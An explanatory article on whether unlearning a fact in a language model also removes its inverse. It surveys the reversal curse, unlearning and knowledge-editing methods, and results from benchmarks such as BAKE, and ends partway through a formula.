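# Does unlearning a fact also remove its inverse? Inverse-relation and logical consistency tests for language models

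## Facts, inverse facts and unlearning

Machine unlearning is the practice of changing a trained model, or the instructions it runs under, so that it no longer has or shows some chosen knowledge. For a large language model, a network trained on a great deal of text to predict the next word, the chosen knowledge is often a single fact. Researchers commonly write a fact as a *triple*, two things with a relation between them:

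(Marie Curie, place of birth, Warsaw)

Marie Curie is the *head* of this triple and Warsaw is its *tail*. The *forward question* gives the head and the relation and asks for the tail, as in "Where was Marie Curie born?" The *inverse question* gives the tail and the relation and asks for the head, as in "Who was born in Warsaw?" An *entailed fact* follows from other facts. For example, Marie Curie was born in Warsaw and Warsaw is in Poland, so she was born in Poland (by today's borders; in 1867 the city belonged to the Russian Empire).

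Suppose a developer trains a model to forget the triple, and the model no longer answers the forward question. It may still name Marie Curie when asked for a famous physicist born in Warsaw. This reveals the whole fact, because the exchange links the person to the city whichever of them was in the question. The model may also still place her birth in Poland. That reveals less, because Poland has many cities, but if the model also says that she went to school in Warsaw, her birthplace is easy to guess.

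Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, give these notions a formal shape. They start from a set of objects $\mathcal{O}$ and a set of relations $\mathcal{T}$, and a knowledge base is then any set of triples $\mathcal{K} \subseteq \mathcal{O} \times \mathcal{T} \times \mathcal{O}$. A *logical rule* has the form $B_1 \wedge \dots \wedge B_n \to A$, where each part is a triple with variables in place of names. The step from Warsaw to Poland uses a rule with two premises:

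(X, place of birth, Y) ∧ (Y, country, Z) → (X, country of birth, Z)

An *inverse relation* needs only one premise, as in (X, place of birth, Y) → (Y, birthplace of, X). This rule also holds in reverse, so the two triples state the same fact. Some family rules, though, hold in only one direction. One that Wu and colleagues use is (B, mother, A) → (A, child, B). If B's mother is A, then A's child is B, but if A's child is B, A might be the father. So a model that has lost the "mother" fact but kept the "child" fact has kept a slightly weaker fact than the original.

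### Relations with one right answer and relations with many

"Capital of" is a nearly one-to-one relation (South Africa, with three capitals, is an exception). The questions "What is the capital of France?" and "Which country has Paris as its capital?" each have one correct answer. Place of birth is many-to-one. Each person has one birthplace, but many people were born in Warsaw, including the logician Alfred Tarski and the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot.

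This makes the inverse hard to test. If a model answers "Who was born in Warsaw?" with "Alfred Tarski", the answer is correct, but it is no evidence either way about whether the model still links Warsaw to Marie Curie. A scorer that searches for "Marie Curie" would record a successful removal, and might well have recorded the same result before any unlearning.

Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026) ran into this problem in *GONE* while building a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, from two public collections of triples. Wikidata contains encyclopedic relations, such as capital and film director, which they consider regular enough for inverse questions with a definite answer. ConceptNet contains everyday associations, such as what a thing is used for. Many of those have several valid answers, so Dahal and colleagues report strict inverse scores only on Wikidata.

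The two collections differ less sharply than that suggests. The Wikidata relations in the benchmark also include citizenship, university attended and headquarters city, and the inverse of citizenship can have many millions of correct answers. Dahal and colleagues instructed their question-writing model to write questions whose expected answer is the only correct one. For a many-to-one relation, that usually means adding detail, as in "Which winner of two Nobel Prizes was born in Warsaw?" But a model may then reach Marie Curie through the prizes without using the birthplace.

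A forward question can also have more right answers than its inverse. *Erasing Without Remembering* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) illustrates reversal with the forward question "Who is the son of Prince Charles?", answered with Prince William, and the reversed question about who William's father is. The forward question has two right answers, because Prince Harry is also a son of Charles, but the inverse has only one.

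### Why people want facts removed

Privacy law motivated most early work on unlearning, according to *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026). The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives individuals a "right to be forgotten", which a person may invoke after a company has already trained a model on their data. *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Jang, Yoon and colleagues, 2022) cites the chatbot Iruda, which led to a lawsuit in 2021 after it produced the home addresses and bank account numbers of real people. The inverse matters in a case like that, because answering "Who lives at this address?" exposes a person about as badly as answering "Where does she live?"

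Later work added other motives for unlearning, such as stopping a model from reproducing copyrighted books or removing knowledge that could help somebody make biological or chemical weapons.

The obvious way to remove unwanted material from a model is to take it out of the training data and retrain from scratch, but this requires a lot of computation. In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) put the original training of Llama2-7b, a model with seven billion weights, at more than 184,000 GPU-hours, or about 21 years on a single graphics processor. Their unlearning run took about one GPU-hour. Jang and colleagues point out that retraining would also have to be repeated for every new deletion request. For a fact as widely known as Marie Curie's birthplace, someone would first have to find all the documents that mention it.

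A model trained without the unwanted material is still useful as a standard of comparison, called the *retrained reference*. Training one is practical when researchers invent the facts and teach them to an existing model through *fine-tuning*, a short extra round of training. Researchers disagree about how to apply this reference to inverse questions.

### How the standard methods work

The methods start from a *forget set*, which contains the facts to remove. Many also use a *retain set*, which contains facts the model must keep. Dahal and colleagues turn each target triple into a question $x$ and its answer $y$, so the forget set for the Curie triple would contain "Where was Marie Curie born?" with the answer "Warsaw". The retain set might contain a question about her profession.

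Gradient ascent is the simplest method. Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights, written $\theta$, to raise the probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ of the right answer. Jang and colleagues showed that running the same procedure with the sign reversed can make language models forget chosen passages of text. In the notation of Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, it minimises

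$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GA}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{FG}}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{FG}}}$ is the average over the forget set. The logarithm of a probability has no floor, so the procedure has no natural place to stop. Even when the answer has become very unlikely, each step can push about as hard as before. Zhang and colleagues found that a model's general usefulness soon drops to zero under this treatment and its output turns to gibberish.

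They proposed NPO, short for negative preference optimisation, as a repair. It minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NPO},\beta}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{FG}}}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right],$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before unlearning and $\beta$ is a positive number that the researcher chooses. The effect is easiest to see in the size of the training steps. NPO pushes in the same direction as gradient ascent, but it multiplies the push for each example by a weight, $2\pi_\theta^\beta / (\pi_\theta^\beta + \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^\beta)$. The weight is 1 at the start and shrinks as the answer becomes less probable than it used to be, which works as a brake.

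The parameter $\beta$ controls how strongly NPO slows unlearning as an answer's probability falls. If the probability has fallen to a thousandth of its old value, the answer's weight is about 0.002 with $\beta = 1$, so NPO has almost stopped lowering its probability. With $\beta = 0.1$, the setting that Wang and colleagues use, the weight is still about 0.67. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the slowing disappears and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

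Preference training for unlearning teaches the model to refuse instead of giving the old answer. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of responses to the same question and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. For unlearning, the preferred response is a refusal such as "I don't know" and the rejected one is the true answer. Wang and colleagues use the name loosely, since the objective they print as DPO contains only the refusal and no rejected answer.

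*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) introduced task vectors. The researcher fine-tunes a copy of the model on the material to be forgotten and records how each weight changed. Fine-tuning makes the copy better at that material, so subtracting the changes from the original model should make it worse.

Eldan and Russinovich's method, now known by the title of their paper, also begins by training a copy of the model further on the unwanted text, in their case the Harry Potter novels. Words that this copy predicts more strongly than the original model are likely to be specific to the books. The researchers also replace names with generic substitutes ("Hogwarts" becomes "Mystic Academy"), collect the model's predictions for the altered text, and fine-tune the model to make such generic predictions when given the original text. They describe the aim as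 forgetting the link between "Harry Potter" and "magic", which is close to treating a fact as a triple.

In-context unlearning changes no weights, so the fact stays in the model. Pawelczyk, Neel and Lakkaraju (2023), in *In-Context Unlearning*, put the examples to be forgotten into the prompt with altered labels, followed by other examples with correct labels, and found that the model's behaviour on the forgotten examples shifted accordingly. Dahal and colleagues use the name for a simpler method, which tells the model that it does not know the answer and should refuse. Wang and colleagues likewise instruct the model to answer as if it had never known about the subject.

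Knowledge editing is a neighbouring field that usually deals with correcting facts, for example when a country gets a new president. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) observed in *Editing as Unlearning* that editing can also remove a fact if the new answer is a refusal. Two editing methods recur in tests of unlearning. *AlphaEdit* (2024) confines the change to a "null space", meaning directions in which the weights can move without disturbing the knowledge meant to be preserved. *WISE* (2024) keeps edits in a separate side memory, and a routing step sends the edited prompt and its paraphrases there while most other queries go through the main model. An inverse question is neither the edited prompt nor a paraphrase of it, so it is an open question whether it would go to the side memory or the main model.

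### The usual check

After unlearning, Dahal and colleagues ask the model the forget-set questions again and score each reply by ROUGE-L recall, roughly the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the reply in the same order. *Unlearning efficacy* is one minus the average recall, so a model that never produces "Warsaw" scores 1. *Locality* is the average recall on the retain set, where a high score means that the model has kept its other knowledge.

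Word overlap measures what a model writes, and a model can stop writing correct answers without forgetting them. Wang and colleagues worked with TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented authors with 20 questions each. They trained LLaMA2-7B towards refusal on 5 per cent of the material, with further training on the retain set. The overlap with correct answers fell to 37 per cent, slightly below the 40 per cent of a reference model that had never seen those authors, which suggested that the unlearning had worked. But the model still assigned the correct answers a length-adjusted probability of 87 per cent, against 15 per cent for the reference model.

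More careful checks rephrase the question, and TOFU includes paraphrases for this purpose. Rephrasing catches a model that has only stopped responding to one wording, but it doesn't change the direction of the question. "In which city did Marie Curie come into the world?" still supplies the name and asks for the city. Even a hundred such variants would not test whether the model can get from Warsaw to Marie Curie.

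Unlearning usually doesn't train on the inverse either. Dahal and colleagues train only on direct questions and hold the inverse ones back for evaluation, so the inverse is in neither the forget set nor the retain set, and no term in the objective targets its answer. They compare their benchmark with TOFU, RWKU (real people and things) and PISTOL (invented facts arranged as a network), and describe it as the only one that tests inverse relations on facts a model learned in its original training.

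Leaving the inverse out may do harm, because suppressing one direction of a fact may not reliably suppress the other. A model trained on "A is B" often fails at questions that need "B is A", which researchers call the reversal curse. If a model can learn one direction without the other, it may also be able to lose one and keep the other.

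## Why a model can know a fact in one direction only

Language models learn to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the text before it. Training on "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" raises the probability of "Warsaw" after "Marie Curie was born in". It does not directly change the probability of "Marie Curie" after a mention of Warsaw, because her name comes first in this sentence. Only text in the other order, such as "Warsaw was the birthplace of Marie Curie", directly trains the model to make that prediction.

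Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, put the point in terms of probability. Take a text of just two tokens, $a$ followed by $b$. The training loss is

$$-\log p_\theta(a) - \log p_\theta(b \mid a).$$

For any consistent set of probabilities, $p(a)\,p(b \mid a) = p(b)\,p(a \mid b)$, so $p(b \mid a)$, $p(a)$ and $p(b)$ together determine $p(a \mid b)$. A language model instead computes $p_\theta(a \mid b)$ by running the network on $b$, and this probability does not appear in the loss.

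A model may still get the inverse right. Neural networks often do well on tasks they weren't directly trained on, and ordinary text states so many facts in both directions that a model could learn the general pattern. Experiments are needed to find out whether models do learn it.

### The original experiments

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested this with fictitious people in *The Reversal Curse*. They had GPT-4 invent names and descriptions, then paired them at random. "Daphne Barrington", for example, became the director of the film "A Journey Through Time". Thirty of these facts appeared in the training text only with the name first, and thirty others only with the description first. Another thirty appeared in both orders, in separate documents, to give the models a chance to learn that such statements are reversible. Every fact came in 30 paraphrases that kept the order. They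 then fine-tuned GPT-3 models of four sizes on the text and tested them with prompts that were not in it.

The largest model, with 175 billion parameters, did well only when the question followed the order of the training text. For the description-first facts, it produced the right name from the description 96.7 per cent of the time, but the right description from the name only 0.1 per cent of the time. For the name-first facts the figures were 50.0 per cent in the trained order and 0.0 per cent in reverse. (The 50 per cent is partly a matter of scoring, since a long description is harder to match exactly than a name.)

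A model might hold some trace of the reverse association that is too weak to produce an answer. Berglund and colleagues tested this on the name-first facts by giving the model each description and comparing the probability of the right name with that of a random name from the same set. They found no significant difference in any of 12 training runs. Each comparison covered only 30 facts, so the test could have missed a very faint trace, but nothing in the figures suggests one. The result was the same with other training settings, a Llama model, and a training set more than ten times as large. Models could easily reverse a statement when it was in the prompt, however, so the failure concerns facts stored in the weights.

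The second experiment used real people, 1,000 popular film celebrities and their parents. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, which gave 1,573 child-parent pairs that it had answered correctly. When the researchers asked for each parent's child in these pairs, GPT-4 succeeded 33 per cent of the time, even though they counted one right answer in ten attempts as a success. For instance, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son.

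This second result is weaker evidence about the cause, because the researchers could not see GPT-4's training data. OpenAI may also have trained GPT-4 to avoid revealing information about individuals, but Llama-1 models without such training showed the same gap. Berglund and colleagues suspect that text about these families usually mentions the celebrity first.

Berglund and colleagues offered only a sketch of the mechanism. Training on "A is B" may change the model's internal representation of A so that it carries information about B. Changing the representation of B as well would be useful, but the update depends only on predicting B from A. In the online discussion of the paper, a reader compared the mechanism to a lookup table, in which an entry that leads from input A to output B is separate from one that leads from input B to output A.

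### How much the training objective explains

If next-word prediction is the cause, a model trained with a different objective should do better. Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, could test this cleanly because the GLM family of models can learn either by predicting the next word or by filling in a hidden stretch of text using the words on both sides. They fine-tuned GLM on the same invented people, with the name always first, and then asked for the name.

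After training by blank-filling, the 2-billion-parameter GLM answered 88 per cent of these reverse questions and the 10-billion-parameter one answered 74 per cent. After training by next-word prediction, the same two models answered none, and Llama models with 7 and 13 billion parameters also answered none. All of them scored between 59 and 72 per cent in the trained direction, so the models had learned the facts in every case. Lv and colleagues then adapted Llama to look at later words during fine-tuning, and its reverse accuracy rose by about 70 percentage points.

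Kitouni and colleagues argue that the problem comes from how a training objective divides a text into what the model sees and what it must predict, and that left-to-right prediction is only one case of it. In one test they paired invented keys with invented values, each several tokens long. Training on next-word prediction gave 100 per cent accuracy from key to value and 0 per cent from value to key. Adding a copy of every text with its tokens in reverse order left value-to-key accuracy at 0, because this also reversed the tokens within each key and value. Training with a fixed share of the tokens hidden gave 21 and 22 per cent in the two directions. When the hidden share varied at random from none to all, accuracy was 100 per cent in both.

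The advantage was smaller on real text. Kitouni and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B, an ordinary next-word model, on Wikipedia passages, and it scored 21 per cent on forward questions and about 5 per cent on backward ones. A much smaller model trained with the random-share objective scored 11 per cent forward and 8 per cent backward. Mistral also scored about 5 per cent on backward questions before fine-tuning, so that score probably came from pretraining text that stated some of these facts in the other order.

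The objective can't fully explain the difference, though. A model that fills blanks may see "[blank] is B" and learn to recover A from a B to the right of the blank. The inverse question puts B on the left, and the objective doesn't guarantee that this skill carries over. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (Jeon, Shin and colleagues, 2026) studies this step in models that generate text by filling blanks in any order. In a one-layer model, B contributes $\alpha_{i,j}\,Y_{A,B}$ to the prediction of A. The factor $Y_{A,B}$ is how strongly B supports A, regardless of B's position, and $\alpha_{i,j}$ is the attention that the blank at position $i$ gives to B at position $j$. Training with B on the right strengthens $Y_{A,B}$, which the model can also use to answer a question with B on the left.

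The way a model represents position affects how well it can recall a fact in reverse. Jeon and colleagues trained one-layer models on pairs in a single order and changed only the position scheme. In sequences of ten tokens, reverse accuracy was 43 per cent with rotary encoding, which is standard in current models. It was 99.8 per cent with a scheme that only adjusts attention by distance, and 11.5 per cent with one that mixes position into the stored content. A one-layer next-word model scored 0.

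Evidence also suggests that next-word models can avoid the reversal curse without seeing any reversed facts. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) added empty statements such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to the training text. A one-billion-parameter model then answered about half of the reversal questions correctly, compared with almost none without the additions.

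Their explanation concerns a simplified one-layer model, whose weights form a matrix with separate blocks for the two directions. Training on forward facts fills the block that leads from heads to tails but leaves every candidate head with the same score in the other block. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (2024) had already traced the curse to asymmetric weights of this kind. When the identity statements are added, the simplest matrix that fits the training text also gives the right head the highest score in the second block. The proof assumes that the model represents "wife of" as the exact opposite of "husband of", which real models do at best only roughly. The experiment still shows that next-word prediction makes the curse likely but not inevitable.

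### Names, answer options and the form of the text

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, attribute the problem to how a model represents people and things. They trained standard transformers, the usual design for language models, on facts in which each entity was a single symbol rather than a name spelled out in tokens. The training data gave both directions for one group of entities and only one direction for another. The models learned to reverse the facts about the second group well, with a mean reciprocal rank between 0.81 and 0.98 (1 means the right answer always came first). Berglund and colleagues had also included facts in both orders, but their models read ordinary names and did not learn to reverse other facts from those examples.

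Wang and Sun conjecture that a model that reads names forms two loosely connected versions of each entity. One version of "Warsaw" forms in the lower layers when the model has just read the word, and another forms in the upper layers when it is about to write it. Learning to write "Warsaw" after "Marie Curie was born in" would then have little effect on how the model processes "Warsaw" when reading it. They also conjecture that similar names share parts of the network, so learning about one person disturbs what the model stores about another.

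The form of the training documents also matters. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned chat models on the invented people and asked each question both open-ended and as multiple choice with four options. The scores for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA2 are below, in per cent. Guessing on the multiple-choice questions would give 25.

| Order in training text | Open question: name given | Open question: description given | Four options: name given | Four options: description given |
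|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | 92.3 | 0.3 | 65.3 | 64.8 |
| Description first | 6.5 | 93.6 | 28.2 | 26.8 |

On open questions, the models showed the usual reversal curse. On multiple-choice questions, a model trained on name-first text could answer in both directions, while a model trained on description-first text did little better than guessing, even on questions it could answer without options. Lin and colleagues attribute this to a tendency to start recall from names. When they told models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing, the fact began with a person's name in 70 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the question. A model given four names can recall a description for each and see which one fits, but only if it learned to get from names to descriptions.

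A right answer to a multiple-choice inverse question is poor evidence of a link from tail to head, because the forward link may be enough to produce it. This affects how to interpret results for more recent models. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They distinguish facts a model has not *encoded* from facts it has encoded but cannot *recall*. A fact counts as encoded if the model can supply it when given the passage that leads up to it. Among encoded facts, GPT-5 (released in 2025) recalled 82.9 per cent when the question followed the order of the source and 74 per cent when it reversed it. When the questions came with answer options, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models.

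Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models hold the association in both directions and only have trouble recalling it. Lin and colleagues' results allow a simpler explanation, that the answer options let the model use the forward association. The test for encoding also runs in the forward direction, so it can't show which explanation is right.

When GPT-5 reasoned before answering, its gap between direct and reversed questions fell from 9 points to 2. Calderon and colleagues think reasoning mainly helps a model find what it has stored. They base this on models built for reasoning, where it recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the encoded facts that the models had failed to recall, but far fewer of the facts they had not encoded. A model would produce the same pattern if it thought of likely candidates and checked each one in the forward direction.

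### Reverse training

If the problem is that the training data lacks text in the other order, developers can create that text. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on every text twice, once as written and once reversed. Reversing every word turns "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" into "Pfeiffer Lee Mary", which is little use for answering a question in normal English, so they also tried reversing the sentence while keeping each name intact, and reversing the order of randomly sized chunks while keeping the words within each chunk in order.

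On artificial pairs with five-word names, models scored 0 per cent in reverse after standard training and 2 per cent after training with word-by-word reversal. They scored 100 per cent when the reversal kept names intact, and also when it used random chunks, if the chunks could be as long as a name.

Biographies of invented people gave a more mixed result. When the reversal kept names intact, accuracy at naming a person from all their details rose from 0 to 99 per cent, but the models still failed almost completely when given only the birth date. Golovneva and colleagues suggest that the model ties the name to the whole set of details, not to each one separately, because the name comes after all of them in a reversed biography. A model can therefore fail an inverse question that gives one detail but answer one that gives more.

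The gain was also modest in realistic pretraining. For a model with 1.4 billion parameters, accuracy at naming a celebrity from a parent's name rose from 0.9 to 3.6 per cent, or from 3.9 to 10.4 per cent with ten tries.

### One stored fact or two

A model that answers in both directions might store a fact once and read it either way, or it might store each direction separately. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) looked for signs of either in models that had overcome the reversal curse. They used either standard blank-filling or a method that gave a left-to-right model a sentence with a blank and trained it to write out the complete sentence. On the invented celebrities, models trained with the first method scored 86.4 per cent in reverse, and those trained with the second scored 45.0 per cent.

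They then repeated the training without ever blanking out the head of the fact. The model still had to fill in relations and tails, using the words on both sides. Reverse accuracy dropped to 0 per cent with both methods, on all three datasets where the researchers could make this change. The models needed practice at producing the head, not just exposure to the whole sentence.

Coda-Forno and colleagues also compared the models' internal activity at the moment of answering. If the two directions shared one stored fact, the activity for "A > B" should resemble that for "B < A" more than it resembles the activity for other facts. Across 20 facts, the activity for the two directions remained very different. A simple classifier also found no distinctive change in activity between a fact and its reverse. In the left-to-right models, this change looked the same as a change to an unrelated fact,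 and in the blank-filling models it looked like a change to another fact about the same head. Coda-Forno and colleagues interpreted these results to mean that the models store the two directions as separate entries. Their classifier could detect only linear patterns, so the entries could still be linked in a more complicated way.

In the shared storage that Jeon and colleagues describe, the entry $Y_{A,B}$ is used to predict A from B, whether B comes before or after A. Predicting B from A depends on a different entry, $Y_{B,A}$, so a model with this storage can still know a fact in one direction only.

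### Removed, or never known

This matters for unlearning largely because facts differ in how often they appear in training data. Golovneva and colleagues point out that very large training sets probably contain the most common facts in both orders, while many rarer facts appear only once or a few times, and so in only one order. In the online discussion, one of the researchers behind the reversal curse gave the same reason for thinking the curse would matter little in practice.

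Common facts are the difficult ones to unlearn. A model has probably read many sentences that lead from Marie Curie to Warsaw and many that lead from Warsaw to Marie Curie, and it may have learned two separate associations from them. Training it to stop answering "Where was Marie Curie born?" targets one of them. Another reader in that discussion compared language models to a database that keeps a separate copy of an address for every member of a household, so that correcting one copy leaves the others unchanged. The comparison goes somewhat beyond the evidence, since Coda-Forno and colleagues studied facts taught in small experiments, not famous facts from pretraining. Changing one association might also affect the other, and experiments on editing model weights can help show whether it does.

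Unlearning can seem to remove the inverse of an obscure fact when the model could not answer the inverse question to begin with. Suppose a developer unlearns 100 facts, and the model then answers 30 of the 100 inverse questions correctly. If inverse forgetting is scored as one minus the share of right answers, it comes to 70 per cent. But if the model could answer only 33 of the questions beforehand, which was GPT-4's rate at naming celebrities from their parents, it has lost just three. It already failed the other 67, though it may have held those facts in a form the questions did not reach. The problem is worse for invented facts that a model has learned from text in only one order, because the experiments of Berglund and colleagues suggest that its inverse score starts near zero.

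The simplest safeguard is to ask the inverse questions before unlearning and keep only those the model gets right. Berglund and colleagues used a more sensitive test, which compares the probability the model gives the right name with the probability it gives a random one. If the right name is no more probable before unlearning, there is no sign of an inverse association to remove. If it is more probable, a researcher can check whether unlearning removes the difference, even when the model never gave the name as its answer.

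The question format has to stay the same before and after unlearning, because it affects what a model can answer. In a multiple-choice test, the model may use the forward association to pick the correct inverse answer, so unlearning the forward direction could lower the score without affecting a separate inverse association. A model may also get an inverse question wrong when it answers immediately but right when it can reason first. A developer who tested only immediate answers would then wrongly record the fact as one the model never learned.

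## What a weight change in one direction does to the other

A small calculation illustrates why the answer depends on how a model stores a fact, though no language model is this simple. Let the vectors $h$ and $t$ stand for the head and tail of a triple, say Marie Curie and Warsaw, and let them be orthonormal (each has length 1 and their dot product is 0). The memory is a matrix, and multiplying it by the vector for one thing gives the vector for the thing associated with it.

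Suppose the memory stores the two directions as separate terms:

$$W = t h^\top + h t^\top.$$

Then $Wh = t(h^\top h) + h(t^\top h) = t$, which is the answer to the forward question. Similarly, $Wt = h$, which is the answer to the inverse. Deleting $t h^\top$ from $W$ leaves only $h t^\top$. The memory then returns nothing for Marie Curie, because $Wh = 0$, but it still returns Marie Curie for Warsaw, because $Wt$ is still $h$.

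Suppose the memory is a single matrix $M = t h^\top$ that the model can read in both directions. Reading it forwards gives $Mh = t$, and reading it backwards gives $M^\top t = h$. The same term produces both answers, so deleting it removes both.

In a real network the two vectors would probably overlap a little. Suppose their dot product is $c$ instead of 0, and unlearning cancels the output of $W$ for $h$ by subtracting $(Wh)h^\top$. The memory then returns $(1-c^2)\,h$ for $t$, so even with an overlap of 0.3, the inverse keeps 91 per cent of its strength.

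The memory with separate terms resembles a simplified language model in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*. That model scores token $y$ after token $x$ as $x^\top \Theta y$. If every token has its own coordinate, the score of token $j$ after token $i$ is the single entry $\Theta_{ij}$, and the reverse score is $\Theta_{ji}$. Training on "$i$, then $j$" changes only row $i$ of the matrix. Gradient ascent uses the same gradient with the opposite sign, so it also changes only row $i$. The reverse score is in row $j$, so unlearning one direction in this model can't affect the other.

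### How an edit rewrites a stored fact

Researchers who edit facts in language models have measured something close to this directly. Much of their work builds on ROME, a method Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). To find where a model recalls a fact, they gave GPT-2 XL 1,000 factual statements and added noise to the name of the head, so that the model tended to lose the answer. They then restored its internal states one at a time to see which brought the answer back. Apart from states just before the answer, the most important were in the middle layers, at the last token of the name. Most of the effect there came from the feed-forward blocks (MLPs), which process each token separately.

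Meng and colleagues therefore treated one of these blocks as a matrix memory. The name of the head produces a key vector $k_*$, and the block's output weights $W$ turn it into a value vector that carries what the model knows about that head. To change a fact, ROME finds a value $v_*$ that makes the model give the new answer, and stores it under the same key:

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}.$$

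The matrix $C$ records which keys are common in ordinary text, and it helps to keep the change from disturbing other facts.

In the toy memory $C$ is just the identity matrix. Replacing the tail $t$ with a new tail $t'$, orthogonal to the other two vectors, then means adding $(t' - t)h^\top$. The result depends on the storage:

| Question put to the memory | Answer with separate terms ($W$) | Answer with one shared matrix ($M$) |
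|---|---|---|
| Forward, from $h$ | $t'$ | $t'$ |
| Old inverse, from $t$ | $h$ | nothing |
| New inverse, from $t'$ | nothing | $h$ |

For unlearning, the old inverse matters, but editing experiments have mostly measured the new one. In the toy memory, either result can be inferred from the other, because the new inverse appears only when the old one disappears.

### Reverse questions in BAKE

Ma, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Untying the Reversal Curse via Bidirectional Language Model Editing*, built the BAKE benchmark to test whether an edited fact also works in reverse. It contains 7,878 deliberately false edits. To make each one, they took two Wikidata facts with the same relation and replaced the object of the first with the object of the second. For example, Paris is the capital of France and London is the capital of England, so the edit makes Paris the capital of England. The edited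 model should complete "Paris is the capital of" with "England".

The reverse question comes from a handwritten template for the inverse relation, in this case "The capital of England is", and the desired answer changes from London to Paris. Ma, Gu and colleagues kept an example only if the unedited model preferred the original answer. Every model therefore scores zero before editing, so an edit gets no credit for something the model could already do.

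BAKE uses only a yes/no question containing both names for 20 relations whose inverse has several right answers. It uses both an open question and a yes/no question for 25 relations whose inverse has one right answer.

A forward edit succeeds if the new answer is now more probable than the old one. Open reverse questions are scored the same way, so Paris only has to become more probable than London.

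That hardly ever happens. In the latest version of the study, AlphaEdit succeeded on 98.45 per cent of edits to LLaMA-3 8B in the edited direction and on 0.88 per cent in reverse. The same pattern appears with older methods and models. These are the results for LLaMA-2 7B on the relations with a single inverse answer, in per cent:

| Method | Edited direction | Reverse, open question | Reverse, yes/no question |
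|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning of one layer | 97.85 | 0.27 | 8.11 |
| ROME | 99.39 | 0.32 | 41.06 |
| AlphaEdit | 99.11 | 0.81 | 37.55 |
| WISE | 99.71 | 3.12 | 43.87 |
| IKE | 96.34 | 45.79 | 76.45 |

The exception is IKE, which changes no weights and instead supplies the new fact in the prompt. On LLaMA-3 8B, it succeeded on 51.78 per cent of the open reverse questions. This fits the finding that models can easily reverse a statement in their prompt. But the original answer remained more likely in nearly half the cases, perhaps because what the model had learned about London still influenced its answers.

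WISE, the method with a side memory, did only slightly better than the others on open questions. The scores don't show whether this was because its routing step sent most reverse questions to the unedited main model or because the side memory had also stored the new fact in only one direction.

The open questions are a stricter test than they seem. The edit doesn't involve London, so a model could form a new link from England to Paris and still prefer London. In the toy memory with one shared matrix, England would retrieve London and Paris equally strongly. A low score on these questions therefore doesn't prove that the edit created no reverse link.

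The probabilities are better evidence, and they show no sign that editing creates even a weak new link in the reverse direction. Ma, Gu and colleagues found that editing LLaMA-2 left the average log-probability of the desired reverse answer unchanged or lowered it. The original answer led the desired one by an average of 34.00 percentage points before editing and 33.86 after editing with ROME.

Damage to a model can look like a change in the reverse direction. An older method called KN, which alters individual "knowledge neurons", scored 12.70 per cent on the open reverse questions with LLaMA-2, while every other method that changed weights in that round of tests stayed below 1 per cent. But KN succeeded on only 46.57 per cent of the edits in the forward direction. In reverse, the probability of the desired answer fell, but that of the original answer fell further, which narrowed the gap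 between them. An unlearning test that only counts missing names has the same weakness, because a damaged model also produces fewer names.

The apparent partial success on yes/no questions may come mostly from the forward link rather than a reverse one. "Is Paris the capital of England?" contains the word Paris, and ROME stored the new fact under Paris. A multiple-choice question that lists the possible heads also lets the model use the forward link.

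### Changing the value or adding a key

An earlier version of the BAKE paper also proposed a remedy, called BIRD. It borrows from the arithmetic of word vectors, in which Paris minus France roughly equals London minus England. If a language model's internal vectors behave in a similar way, a head plus a relation should land near the tail, and the tail plus the inverse relation should land near the head. BIRD adds these two conditions to the objective that ROME uses to choose the new value:

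$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{final}} = \mathcal{L} + \alpha\left[\mathcal{L}_1 + \mathcal{L}_2 - \beta(\mathcal{L}_3 + \mathcal{L}_4)\right].$$

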